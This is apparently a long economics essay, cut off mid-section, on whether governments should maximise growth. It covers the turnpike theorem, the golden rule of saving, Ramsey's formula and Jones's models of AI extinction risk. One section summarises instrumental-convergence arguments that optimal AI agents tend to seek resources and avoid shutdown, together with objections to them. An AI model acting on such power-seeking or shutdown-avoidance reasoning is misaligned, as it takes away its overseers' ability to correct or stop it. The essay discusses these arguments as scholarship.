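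In the early Cold War, leaders pursued growth to rebuild their countries and to keep up with a hostile power. Philipsen calls the pursuit of growth "mindless" because nobody deliberates about its purpose. That may describe later habits, but it is a poor description of this period.

By late 1969, critics were attacking GNP both as a national goal and as a measure of performance, Milton Moss recalls in his *Introduction* to a conference volume. Governments kept the growth target through the economic crisis of the 1970s, partly because growth helped calm social conflict and partly because no alternative was as easy to use. GDP is still the number governments watch most closely, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*.

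### What states need growth for

Philipsen says that pay, government budgets and pensions all depend on a growing economy. If so, a government has reasons to want growth even if its citizens already have enough goods. Whether it needs growth itself or could manage with different taxes and institutions depends on the problem it is trying to solve.

The strongest case for states to pursue growth is military. Suppose two rival states each produce 100 and spend 5 percent of it on defence. One then stops growing while the other grows by 3 percent a year. After 25 years, the growing state produces 209 and can spend 10.5 on defence without raising the share. The other would have to double its share to keep up, and after 50 years it would have to spend about 22 percent of its output. A state can therefore stop growing for a while as its rival continues, but it will have less and less left for everything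 else. Even leaders who want only to be left in peace, like the farmer with the armed neighbour, have a reason to pursue growth.

This state needs to keep pace with its rival. If both grew by 3 percent, neither would be any safer than if both had stopped. An alliance or an arms treaty could provide the same security, provided each side could check that the other was complying. Otherwise each has reason to keep growing, and to suspect the other of doing so. Output is also only a rough guide to military power, because an economy made up largely of services such as banks and restaurants cannot quickly switch to making tanks.

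The link between government debt and growth is simpler. Suppose a government owes 100, its country produces 100 a year, and it pays interest of 3 percent above inflation. If its taxes cover everything except the interest, it will owe 103 a year later. If output also grows by 3 percent, the debt still equals a year's output. But if output grows by only 1 percent, the debt rises to 102 percent of output, and the government needs extra taxes or spending cuts worth about 2 percent of output to keep it at 100 percent.

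A government could therefore manage without growth if it collected enough tax to pay the interest, which is 3 percent of output in this example. Lower interest rates would help as much as higher growth. Growth makes debt easier to manage, especially for a government that borrowed on the assumption that growth would continue.

Growth helps with pensions, though less directly than people often assume. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a pension is half the average wage and there are four workers for each pensioner, each worker contributes 12.5 percent of their wage. If ageing reduces this to two workers per pensioner, the contribution rises to 25 percent, and take-home pay on a wage of 100 falls from 87.50 to 75.

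If wages rise by 1.5 percent a year while this happens over 30 years, the wage reaches 156. Workers still contribute 25 percent, because pensions have risen with wages, but their take-home pay rises to 117. Growth therefore lets them contribute more and still be better off, without reducing the share of income they contribute. Retiring later would reduce that share, as would lowering pensions relative to wages, which redistributes income from the old to the young.

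Galbraith's argument also applies to employment. If each hour of work produces 2 percent more every year and total output stays the same, then after ten years the economy needs 82 hours of work for every 100 it needed before. If hours per worker don't change, 18 percent of workers will have no job. Output growth of 2 percent a year would keep them all employed.

Cutting the working week from 40 hours to about 33 would also keep them employed. If hourly pay rose with output per hour, nobody's weekly pay would fall. This is hard to do in practice, because a hospital short of nurses cannot make up the missing hours with bricklayers, and employers may keep the savings. But the problem comes from how an economy shares out work and income, so it does not call for growth as such. In a sudden recession, however, people lose their jobs before anyone can rearrange working hours, so a government has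 good reason to restore output quickly.

Institutional changes could therefore replace much of what growth does for a state, though each would leave somebody worse off. Higher taxes leave people with less to spend, and later retirement takes years of leisure from older workers. Growth can pay for a new claim without visibly taking anything from anyone, which helps politicians who have to win elections. Schmelzer argues that growth turned conflicts between social groups into technical questions about output. A government may therefore "need" growth mainly because it cannot get agreement on the alternatives.

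### Britain's growth mission and AI

The British government put growth first among its five missions after taking office in 2024. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Growth is the government's goal, but is all growth the same?*, Katherine Trebeck recalls that Keir Starmer, while in opposition, wanted the fastest growth in the G7 group of large rich democracies. He reportedly said he would approve whatever helped growth and reject whatever did not. By early 2025, as Prime Minister, he was describing AI as a chance to "turbocharge growth".

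Trebeck accuses the government of confusing means with ends. Starmer's rule, read literally, is growth maximisation, because no other goal can outweigh growth. But Trebeck also mentions plans for employment rights and clean energy, and ministers probably did not judge these by growth alone. A government can put growth first because it expects growth to pay for everything else. That belief about means would be mistaken if the money did not arrive. Trebeck has some evidence that it is mistaken, since the UK's poverty rate has changed little in recent years, whether growth was high or low.

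AI would also help with some of a state's needs more than others. If it raised output without any new hiring, a government that taxed the extra profits could pay down its debt or buy more weapons, but a government that wanted growth for jobs would gain very little.

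## When faster growth serves almost any goal

Keir Starmer's reported rule of approving whatever helps growth would make sense if a larger economy helped with nearly everything a government might want. The best argument that it does starts with compounding, in which each year's growth adds to an economy larger than the year before.

An income of 10,000 dollars that grows by 1 percent a year reaches about 27,000 dollars after 100 years. At 2 percent it reaches about 72,400. Suppose the faster path required a sacrifice that left people with only 9,000 dollars to spend at the start. They would overtake the slower path after 11 years and have about 65,200 dollars after 100. A government that wanted its successors to have better hospitals, a stronger army or larger national parks would choose the faster path in each case, and it could decide among those goals later.

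The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the higher growth rate lasting, because a temporary rise in growth only lifts the level of output. In the standard growth model, which the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956, even saving a larger share of income every year speeds up growth only for a time. Compounding is therefore a very strong reason to support anything that permanently speeds up growth, but a much weaker reason to support most of what governments can do.

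### The turnpike theorem

The turnpike theorem in economics gives a more surprising reason to grow as fast as possible. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that makes goods out of other goods, and showed that it has a maximum rate at which all its stocks can grow together. *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) traces the turnpike theorem to a memorandum Paul Samuelson wrote in 1949. The theorem reached a wider public in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), by Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow.

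The turnpike theorem concerns a planner who cares only about the stock of goods at some distant date. Keeler's *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970) summarises the theorem as the result that long, efficient paths of accumulation stay near the path of fastest balanced growth most of the time. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow compared that path to a turnpike, an American toll road, which saves drivers time on a long journey even if it is out of their way.

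Suppose an economy has only wheat and tools. In a year, one unit of wheat and one tool can produce 2.4 units of either good, and production uses up both inputs. The economy starts with 100 of each. If it divides production equally between the two goods, it has 120 of each a year later, so it grows by 20 percent.

Now suppose the planner wants as much wheat as possible after ten years and has no use for tools. Making only wheat from the start would yield 240 units after a year, but production would then stop for lack of tools. The best plan is to make equal amounts of both goods for nine years, which yields 516 of each, then only wheat in the tenth. The economy ends with 1,238 units of wheat. If the planner instead devoted 55 percent of production to wheat during the first nine years, the shortage of tools would cut the final harvest to 480.

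A planner who wanted only tools should do exactly the same for nine years and then make only tools. Someone watching the first nine years could not tell the two planners apart, or rule out that both just wanted growth. The starting point also matters little. If the economy started with 100 units of wheat and only 50 tools, it could make 60 of each and be on the fastest path within a year.

The result assumes that nobody consumes anything for pleasure until the end. Von Neumann's model treats what workers consume as an input to production, like fuel. If the people in the example used up 10 units of each good for pleasure at the start, the final harvest would fall by 124 units of wheat. The planner would count this only as a loss, but the people who lived through the ten years might not. A state that expects a war on a known date might reason like this planner, but most governments have citizens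 who want to live well in the meantime.

According to Khan and Piazza, economists in the decade after 1958 built on earlier work by Frank Ramsey to extend the theory to planners who value consumption along the way. Good paths still converge on a turnpike in these models, but the turnpike is now the path that sustains the best consumption. Under a formula for the optimal growth rate, that rate is usually below the maximum. Khan and Piazza apply the theory to forests, and remark that a forest, unlike an ordinary stock of capital, is also desirable in itself. A planner who agrees has a reason to leave some trees standing even when felling them would speed up accumulation.

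### Resources as a means for artificial agents

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar argument about AI. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. For example, an AI system trying to cure a disease and one trying to make paperclips would both find money, electricity and computers useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the means that they and others have proposed, including resources, information, staying in operation and keeping options open. Tarsney thinks most of these are forms of power, much as Hobbes counted riches as power.

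Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea its best-known mathematical form, and they mention turnpike theory as a related result. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Its policy determines what it does in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. They define the power of a state s as

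POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over many possible reward functions. γ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front converts the total into a per-step figure.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3.

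Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can shut down or go on to A or B, where it can stay, and the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A or B is the best outcome in four of the six possible orders, so in those four an optimal agent avoids shutting down. If it had 99 alternatives to shutting down, one of them would be best in 99 percent of the orders. Their general theorem is that if one action leads to a copy of everything a second action leads to, and perhaps more, the first is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second.

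The theorem assumes an optimal agent that can see exactly which state it is in, and an environment with the required symmetry. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the optimality assumption and requires only that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the decision-maker towards other outcomes. Turner has since said that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about AI safety. The claim closest to economic growth, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, is only a conjecture in the original paper.

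Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents need not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He is arguing against the strong claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Extra output can likewise be useful to a country without being worth what the country gives up to get it.

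He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting rearrangements. There are more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but it does not follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal. In another example, he replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would then favour entering the network. If a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

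This seems a serious problem for predictions about deliberately trained systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Tarsney defends the weaker claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome should take the first option, which guarantees a satisfactory result, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only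 one outcome should take the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3.

Growth serves almost any goal only if it leaves a country able to do everything it could have done without that growth, and more. Richer countries usually meet this condition, but one that got rich by felling an ancient forest can no longer choose to have that forest. Whether it made a good choice then depends on what its people want.

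### Cowen's ethical case

The American economist Tyler Cowen uses compounding to argue for a moral rule in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He begins by replacing GDP with a broader measure, "Wealth Plus", which also counts leisure, unpaid household work and the benefits of a good environment. If a country raised its output by making everyone work on Saturdays, the lost leisure would count against the gain.

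Almost every policy helps some people and harms others, and philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen thinks sustained growth makes this problem less pressing. If one society grows faster than another for long enough, it will be so far ahead in health, comfort and opportunity that people with very different values will prefer it. He calculates that if the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was.

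Such gains take a long time to arrive, so the argument also depends on a low discount rate. At a rate of 5 percent a year, saving one life today counts for as much as saving about 131 lives a century from now. Cowen believes a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live, and argues for a rate close to zero. At that rate, the benefits of growth to later generations outweigh most short-term losses.

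Finally, he argues that a government should maximise the sustainable growth of Wealth Plus without violating basic human rights, which he treats as nearly absolute. It could not kill or enslave innocent people even if this made everyone's descendants richer. His rule is therefore not strict growth maximisation, because rights come before growth and several other goals are part of what he measures.

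The best objection relies on Cowen's own discount rate. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth must slow at some point. Faster growth would then bring civilisation to its highest level perhaps 100 years sooner. If civilisation could last a million years at that level, reducing the risk of its destruction by one percentage point would add 10,000 such years on average. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

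Cowen can fairly reply that he asks for sustainable growth, and that richer societies can afford more protection against disasters. But someone who gives future people equal weight would still judge a new technology mainly by how it affects the chance of survival, and only secondly by its contribution to growth.

### Friedman on growth and tolerance

Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, fair and democratic. He suggests that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. If incomes stagnate, they can feel successful only by outranking someone else. When people live better than they did before, they worry less about staying ahead of their neighbours, so they are more willing to give opportunities to immigrants,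 minorities and the poor.

Unlike Cowen's, this argument depends on the rate of growth, not the level of income. A very rich country would lose the benefit if it stopped growing, while a poor one could enjoy it as long as most of its people were becoming better off. The argument therefore gives rich countries a reason to keep growing even if they do not need more goods. Friedman supports it with examples from history, such as linking the spread of racial segregation laws in the United States in the late nineteenth century to hard times, and the civil rights laws of the 1960s to rapid growth.

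Friedman admits that the Great Depression does not fit, since Americans responded to it with the New Deal, a large expansion of help for the poor and unemployed. One major exception matters when there are so few episodes to compare. China is another difficult case because it grew very fast for decades without becoming a democracy. *Income and Democracy* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues, tested the related claim that rising income makes countries more democratic. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, but the paper found no sign of this effect when it looked at changes within countries. This suggests that other features of a country's history can make it both rich and democratic. It does not refute Friedman's claim that stagnation makes people less generous, because the paper studied income levels over long periods.

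### Poverty and national income

The evidence that growth reduces poverty is stronger. In *Growth Is Good for the Poor* (2002), the World Bank economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay compared 92 countries over four decades and found that, on average, the incomes of the poorest fifth rose at the same rate as average income overall. A later study by Dollar, Kraay and Tatjana Kleineberg, with more countries and newer data, found a similar result for the poorest two-fifths. The share of income going to the poor changed little in most cases, so their gains depended mainly on how fast the whole economy grew.

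When incomes grow at the same rate, the poor still gain fewer dollars because they start with less. Measures of relative poverty might not change either. Under Britain's best-known measure, a household is poor if its income is below 60 percent of the median, the income of the household in the middle. If every income doubled, the poverty line would double too, and just as many people would fall below it. The finding is also an average, and in some countries the poor gained much less than others did.

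A further objection is that governments can help the poor more directly. Someone who lives on 1.50 dollars a day would need 35 years of growth at 2 percent a year to reach 3 dollars, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, whereas a cash payment could get them there at once. How well this works depends on how rich the country is. If average income is 100 dollars a day and one person in twenty is 1.50 dollars short of the line, closing the gap would take less than 0.1 percent of national income. But in a country with an average income of 2 dollars a day, even sharing income equally would leave everyone below the line. Such a country cannot end extreme poverty without growth or large transfers from abroad.

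## Why the best growth rate is below the highest possible

A very poor country needs growth, but if it invested everything it produced, its people would have nothing to eat. Rich countries also give up consumption when they invest. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, and in their standard models, the fastest possible growth is best only under unusual assumptions.

### The golden rule of saving

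Solow's growth model shows how a country can save too much. In the model, a higher saving rate speeds up growth only for a time. Output depends on capital, such as machines, buildings and roads, but with diminishing returns, so a second tractor adds less to a farm's harvest than the first. If output per worker is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power of one third, doubling capital per worker raises output per worker by 26 percent.

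A country must also invest every year just to keep its capital in step with its workforce. Suppose this takes 8 percent of the capital stock: 5 percent to replace what wears out, 1 percent to equip a growing population, and 2 percent to keep up with technology that makes each worker more productive. Economists call this maintaining capital per "effective worker". If k is capital per effective worker and s is the share of output saved, the economy settles down where saving just covers this need:

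s × k^(1/3) = 0.08 × k.

Output per effective worker is then proportional to √s, and consumption to (1 − s) × √s. The table sets output at 100 for a country that saves one third of its output.

| Share saved | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 77 | 62 |
| One third | 100 | 67 |
| 60 percent | 134 | 54 |
| 90 percent | 164 | 16 |
| 100 percent | 173 | 0 |

Raising the saving rate from one third to 60 percent increases output by about 34 percent but cuts consumption by about 20 percent. At 60 percent, an extra 100 dollars of capital adds only 4.44 dollars to yearly output and takes 8 dollars a year to maintain. At one third, it adds exactly the 8 dollars needed to maintain it, so no other saving rate gives higher consumption in the long run.

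The American economist Edmund Phelps called this the golden rule in 1961, because each generation saves the share it would have wanted earlier generations to save. A country that saves more than this share can make every generation better off by saving less. If it cuts its saving rate from 60 percent to one third, consumption rises immediately from 54 to 89, then gradually falls to 67, which is still higher than before the cut.

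A country that saves 20 percent of its income has a harder choice. If it raises its saving rate to one third, consumption first drops from 62 to 52 and only later rises to 67. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on how much weight each generation should get.

### Ramsey's formula

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey had worked on that problem in 1928. His planner, unlike the one in the turnpike theorem, cares about consumption in every year. In the modern version of his model, consumption per person on the best path grows at the rate

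g = (r − ρ) / γ.

Here r is the net return on investment, after replacing what wears out. ρ (rho) is the discount rate, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

If r is 6 percent, someone who gives up 100 dollars of consumption this year can consume 106 dollars more next year. If ρ is 1 percent, next year's wellbeing counts for 1 percent less. People will also be richer next year because consumption grows by g percent, and each 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about γ percent. The planner should increase investment as long as the return exceeds the sum of these two losses, and stop increasing it when r = ρ + γg. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the same condition, written as a rule for how fast the value of an extra dollar falls.

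The fairest test of growth maximisation is an economy without diminishing returns, where extra saving raises growth permanently. Suppose such an economy starts with wealth of 100 and earns 6 percent a year on its wealth, however large that becomes. If people reinvest everything, the economy grows by 6 percent a year and nobody ever consumes anything. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the best growth rate is 5 percent if γ is 1, and people consume 1 of the first year's income of 6. If γ is 2, the best rate is 2.5 percent, and they consume 3.5. Consumption on the 5 percent path stays below that on the 2.5 percent path for about 50 years.

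Choosing γ is partly a moral judgement about how much people should sacrifice for others who are richer or poorer than they are. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, so a sacrifice of one dollar today must provide at least four dollars to a generation that is twice as rich to be worthwhile. γ also measures how much a person dislikes risk, though it isn't obvious that one number should measure both. Someone might refuse to gamble with their own income and still not mind saving for richer grandchildren.

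A discount rate near zero, which Cowen favours, brings the best growth rate closer to the maximum. If the discount rate is exactly zero and γ is 1, the formula gives 6 percent, the growth rate from reinvesting everything. No best plan then exists, because the planner can always do better by postponing consumption further. But if γ is 2, even a planner who cares equally about every generation should choose 3 percent.

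With diminishing returns, as in the golden rule example, saving cannot change the long-run growth rate of 2 percent per person, so the formula determines how much to save. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 2, the net return must be 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent, which the country reaches by saving about 27 percent of its output. This is below the golden rule saving rate because the planner will not ask poorer generations to consume less so that richer ones can gain slightly more.

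### Leisure

A growth maximiser would also sacrifice people's free time, because longer hours produce more output to invest. Growth models can account for this loss by including leisure in the utility function.

Suppose people have 100 hours a week to divide between work and free time, consume in proportion to the hours they work, and have welfare equal to log(consumption) + 1.5 × log(free time). Their welfare is highest when they work 40 hours. Working 80 hours would double output but cut free time from 60 hours to 20. They would be as badly off as if they had kept working 40 hours and lost 62 percent of their consumption.

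Higher productivity does not change the best working week in this example, because γ is 1. If γ is 2, and leisure is weighted so that 40 hours is again best at first, people should cut their week to about 30 hours when output per hour doubles. Output then rises by only 52 percent. Keynes expected working hours to fall as people grew richer. A country where this happened would grow more slowly than it could, but its people would still become better off.

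### Why safety gains value as people grow richer

New technology can also kill people. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, compares growth to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, each generation decides whether to do research. The research usually raises consumption by a proportion ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills them. It is worth doing, to a close approximation, if

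ḡ > π / (1 − π) × v(c).

v(c) is the value of a period of life divided by consumption in that period. In a later paper, Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about 250,000 dollars and average consumption at about 40,000, so v is about 6 today. If γ is 2 and c is consumption relative to today's, then v = 7c − 1. Life therefore becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. A talk by Jones (2025) gives the intuition that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television as much as more years in which to enjoy what they have.

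Suppose each round of research raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster. The research is worth doing while v is below about 20. If γ is 2, people should stop when consumption reaches about three times today's level. If γ is 1, they should stop only after consumption has risen about a millionfold. In the version Jones studies with γ below 1, the value of life only keeps pace with consumption, so if the research is worth doing at first, it remains worth doing however much consumption grows.

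This model leaves out research that makes people safer, such as work on vaccines. Jones adds it by letting scientists and workers choose between two sectors, one for consumption and one for saving lives. As people grow richer, it becomes best to move more scientists and workers into saving lives. This might slow the growth of consumption from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but with this addition to the model, consumption still never stops growing. GDP growth need not slow, because GDP includes life-saving goods, so a government that looked only at GDP could miss the change.

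Hall and Jones (2004), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, point out that Americans had spent a rising share of their resources on health for half a century. The theory predicts this, but the share could also have risen for other reasons, such as higher medical prices.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Using it for another year is worth the risk as long as v is below 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

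| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards, relative to today | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the limit for v drops to 5. Since v is already 6, people should not use the AI at all at any of these values of γ. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, so the results show how sensitive the decision is, not what anyone should do.

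In a second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they first adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting, in percent.

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
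| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

Infinite consumption is worth so little when γ is 2 because utility then has a ceiling. In Jones's calibration the ceiling is 7 and people today are at 6, so infinite consumption could add only one unit. Ordinary growth would take them part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk from 14 percent to about 7 percent.

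The benefit of longer lives has no such limit. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people who want to stay alive can compare that gain directly with the risk of extinction. Unless γ is close to 1, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical progress, because economic growth alone would not justify it.

In more recent work, Trammell and Jones challenge the idea of a fixed ceiling. Their example is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich when he died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available at the time would have done little for him, but a new medicine might have saved him. If progress mainly creates new goods, it can raise the ceiling.

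If welfare has a fixed ceiling, as is usually assumed, it has roughly doubled in the United States since 1940. Trammell and Jones instead estimate welfare from how much people will pay to avoid a risk of death, and find that it has risen by a factor of 5 or 7. Their results are preliminary, and changing the interest rate they use by one percentage point changes their estimate of yearly welfare growth by the same amount. If they are broadly right and AI brings important new goods, the acceptable risks in the table for a γ of 2 or 3 could be too low.

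### Spending to make AI safer

People might also pay to make AI safer before using it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on a life, about 10 million dollars. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

How much to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over the next decade, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. A growth maximiser would prefer to put that money into factories and computers.

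Because the true figures are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, typically because the risk was very small or the spending ineffective. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose for these values. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The calculation gives a good reason to measure that effect, but a weaker reason to commit to any particular share.

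### When faster growth lowers the risk

In Jones's models, more growth means more danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach almost the opposite conclusion, that faster growth can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. By a catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

They begin with dangers that come from living with a technology, such as nuclear weapons. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. Cumulative risk is then

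∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Faster progress reduces the time people spend at each level of technology, and so the risk they run there. Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 50 years, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Passing through it twice as fast would cut the total risk from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent. If technology stopped advancing at that stage, the chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 20,000.

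Speed helps only if later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that they could be because, as Jones says, richer people are willing to pay more for safety. In their second model, technology always adds to the danger, but a government can reduce it by banning risky products or paying for protection. At first people are poor and the government does nothing, so the risk rises. Later the government sacrifices more and more consumption for safety, and the risk falls. In a simulation with a γ of 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

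This result has several conditions:

- γ must be above 1, or the risk never falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible.
- A society that puts all its extra output into safety must be able to reduce the risk.
- Progress must speed up across the board, because faster progress in dangerous technologies alone could make matters worse.
- The government must make the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety, although it need not care much about the distant future.

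The result is also less clear when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever scientists run it, running it sooner doesn't change the cumulative risk, but never running it avoids the danger. If running two experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running one after the other, faster development can increase the risk. A good government may be able to offset this, for example with a pandemic detection system that protects against both experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other safety measures, such as laboratory equipment, must be bought again for every experiment.

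The condition about government seems the hardest to satisfy, because wealth does little for safety if competition prevents anyone from spending it on safety. One commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries may build dangerous technology however rich they are, because they fear that a rival will conquer them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger from very capable AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical problems.

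Slowing down may also help if safety research needs time. Gan models an AI company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development plan. If it waits a year while its computing power quadruples, it can follow the plan with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for more safety research. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one such policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. These numbers are only as reliable as those judgements, but they show that a delay devoted to safety research can have a very different effect from slower growth across the whole economy.

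In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is usually positive and may be high. Faster growth allows people both more consumption and more safety until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between the two. Someone who cared only about survival might therefore want technology to advance faster than it does now, but not as fast as possible.

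### Whose welfare the models count

The recommendations depend on which people the models include. In *Life and Growth*, each generation cares only about itself, and Jones's main estimate for AI safety spending gives no weight to future generations. If he also counts as many future people as are alive today, the best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Giving future people more weight can favour either caution or risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, if AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because the model adds up the welfare of everyone alive, and longer lives mean more people alive at any time. Someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival would reject this conclusion.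 Jones also notes that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction would be worse.

The models also assume that everyone consumes the same amount. Suppose two people have the same preferences, with a γ of 2, but one consumes half the average and the other twice the average. If AI raises both their incomes by 10 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the poorer person should want to use it for about 11 years, at a total risk of about 11 percent. The richer person should refuse to use it at all, unless their own consumption would grow by more than 13 percent a year. Owners of AI companies might expect gains that large, so they could reasonably want to continue even if equally rich people who owned no shares in AI wanted to stop.

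## How GDP growth and welfare can come apart

Models like Jones's treat consumption as a single quantity, so growth of 10 percent means 10 percent more of everything. Real economies make millions of different goods, whose output grows at different rates. Statisticians average these rates to get a single figure, and their method can make growth appear to slow even as people become better off.

### How real GDP combines different goods

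Suppose a household spends 80 percent of its money on food and 20 percent on phones. This year it gets 1 percent more food and 10 percent more phones, so its real consumption grows by 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the general rule as

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ.

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ (sigma) is that good's share of total spending. Real GDP applies the same rule to everything a country produces, including machines and buildings. The shares change as spending patterns shift, so statisticians keep updating them and link each year's growth to the previous year's.

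Spending shares make sensible weights because they reflect how much people want each good. A household that spends 20 percent of its budget on phones would give up about 0.2 percent of its budget for 1 percent more phones.

The average tracks welfare properly only if everyone has the same preferences and budget shares do not change with income. Economists call such preferences homothetic, which means that someone who prefers one basket of goods to another also prefers twice the first to twice the second. For example, a millionaire and a cleaner might both spend 80 percent of their budgets on food and 20 percent on phones. The formula food^0.8 × phones^0.2 would then give a higher score to baskets they like better. This score rises by 0.8 percent when food rises by 1 percent, and by 0.2 percent when phones do, so its growth is the same weighted average that statisticians calculate. More real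 consumption is then always better, and it makes no difference whether food or phones grow first. The score only ranks baskets, so doubling it need not make anyone twice as happy.

Nobody would keep spending the same share of their budget on each good as they got richer. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

### Food and string quartets

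Trammell's main example is an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets. Once people can hear a meaningful number of performances, that number grows by 1 percent a year, while food output keeps growing by 5 percent. People's welfare is the sum of what they gain from food and from music. Each gain has a ceiling, because a person can benefit only so much from eating apples or hearing the same violinist on a given day.

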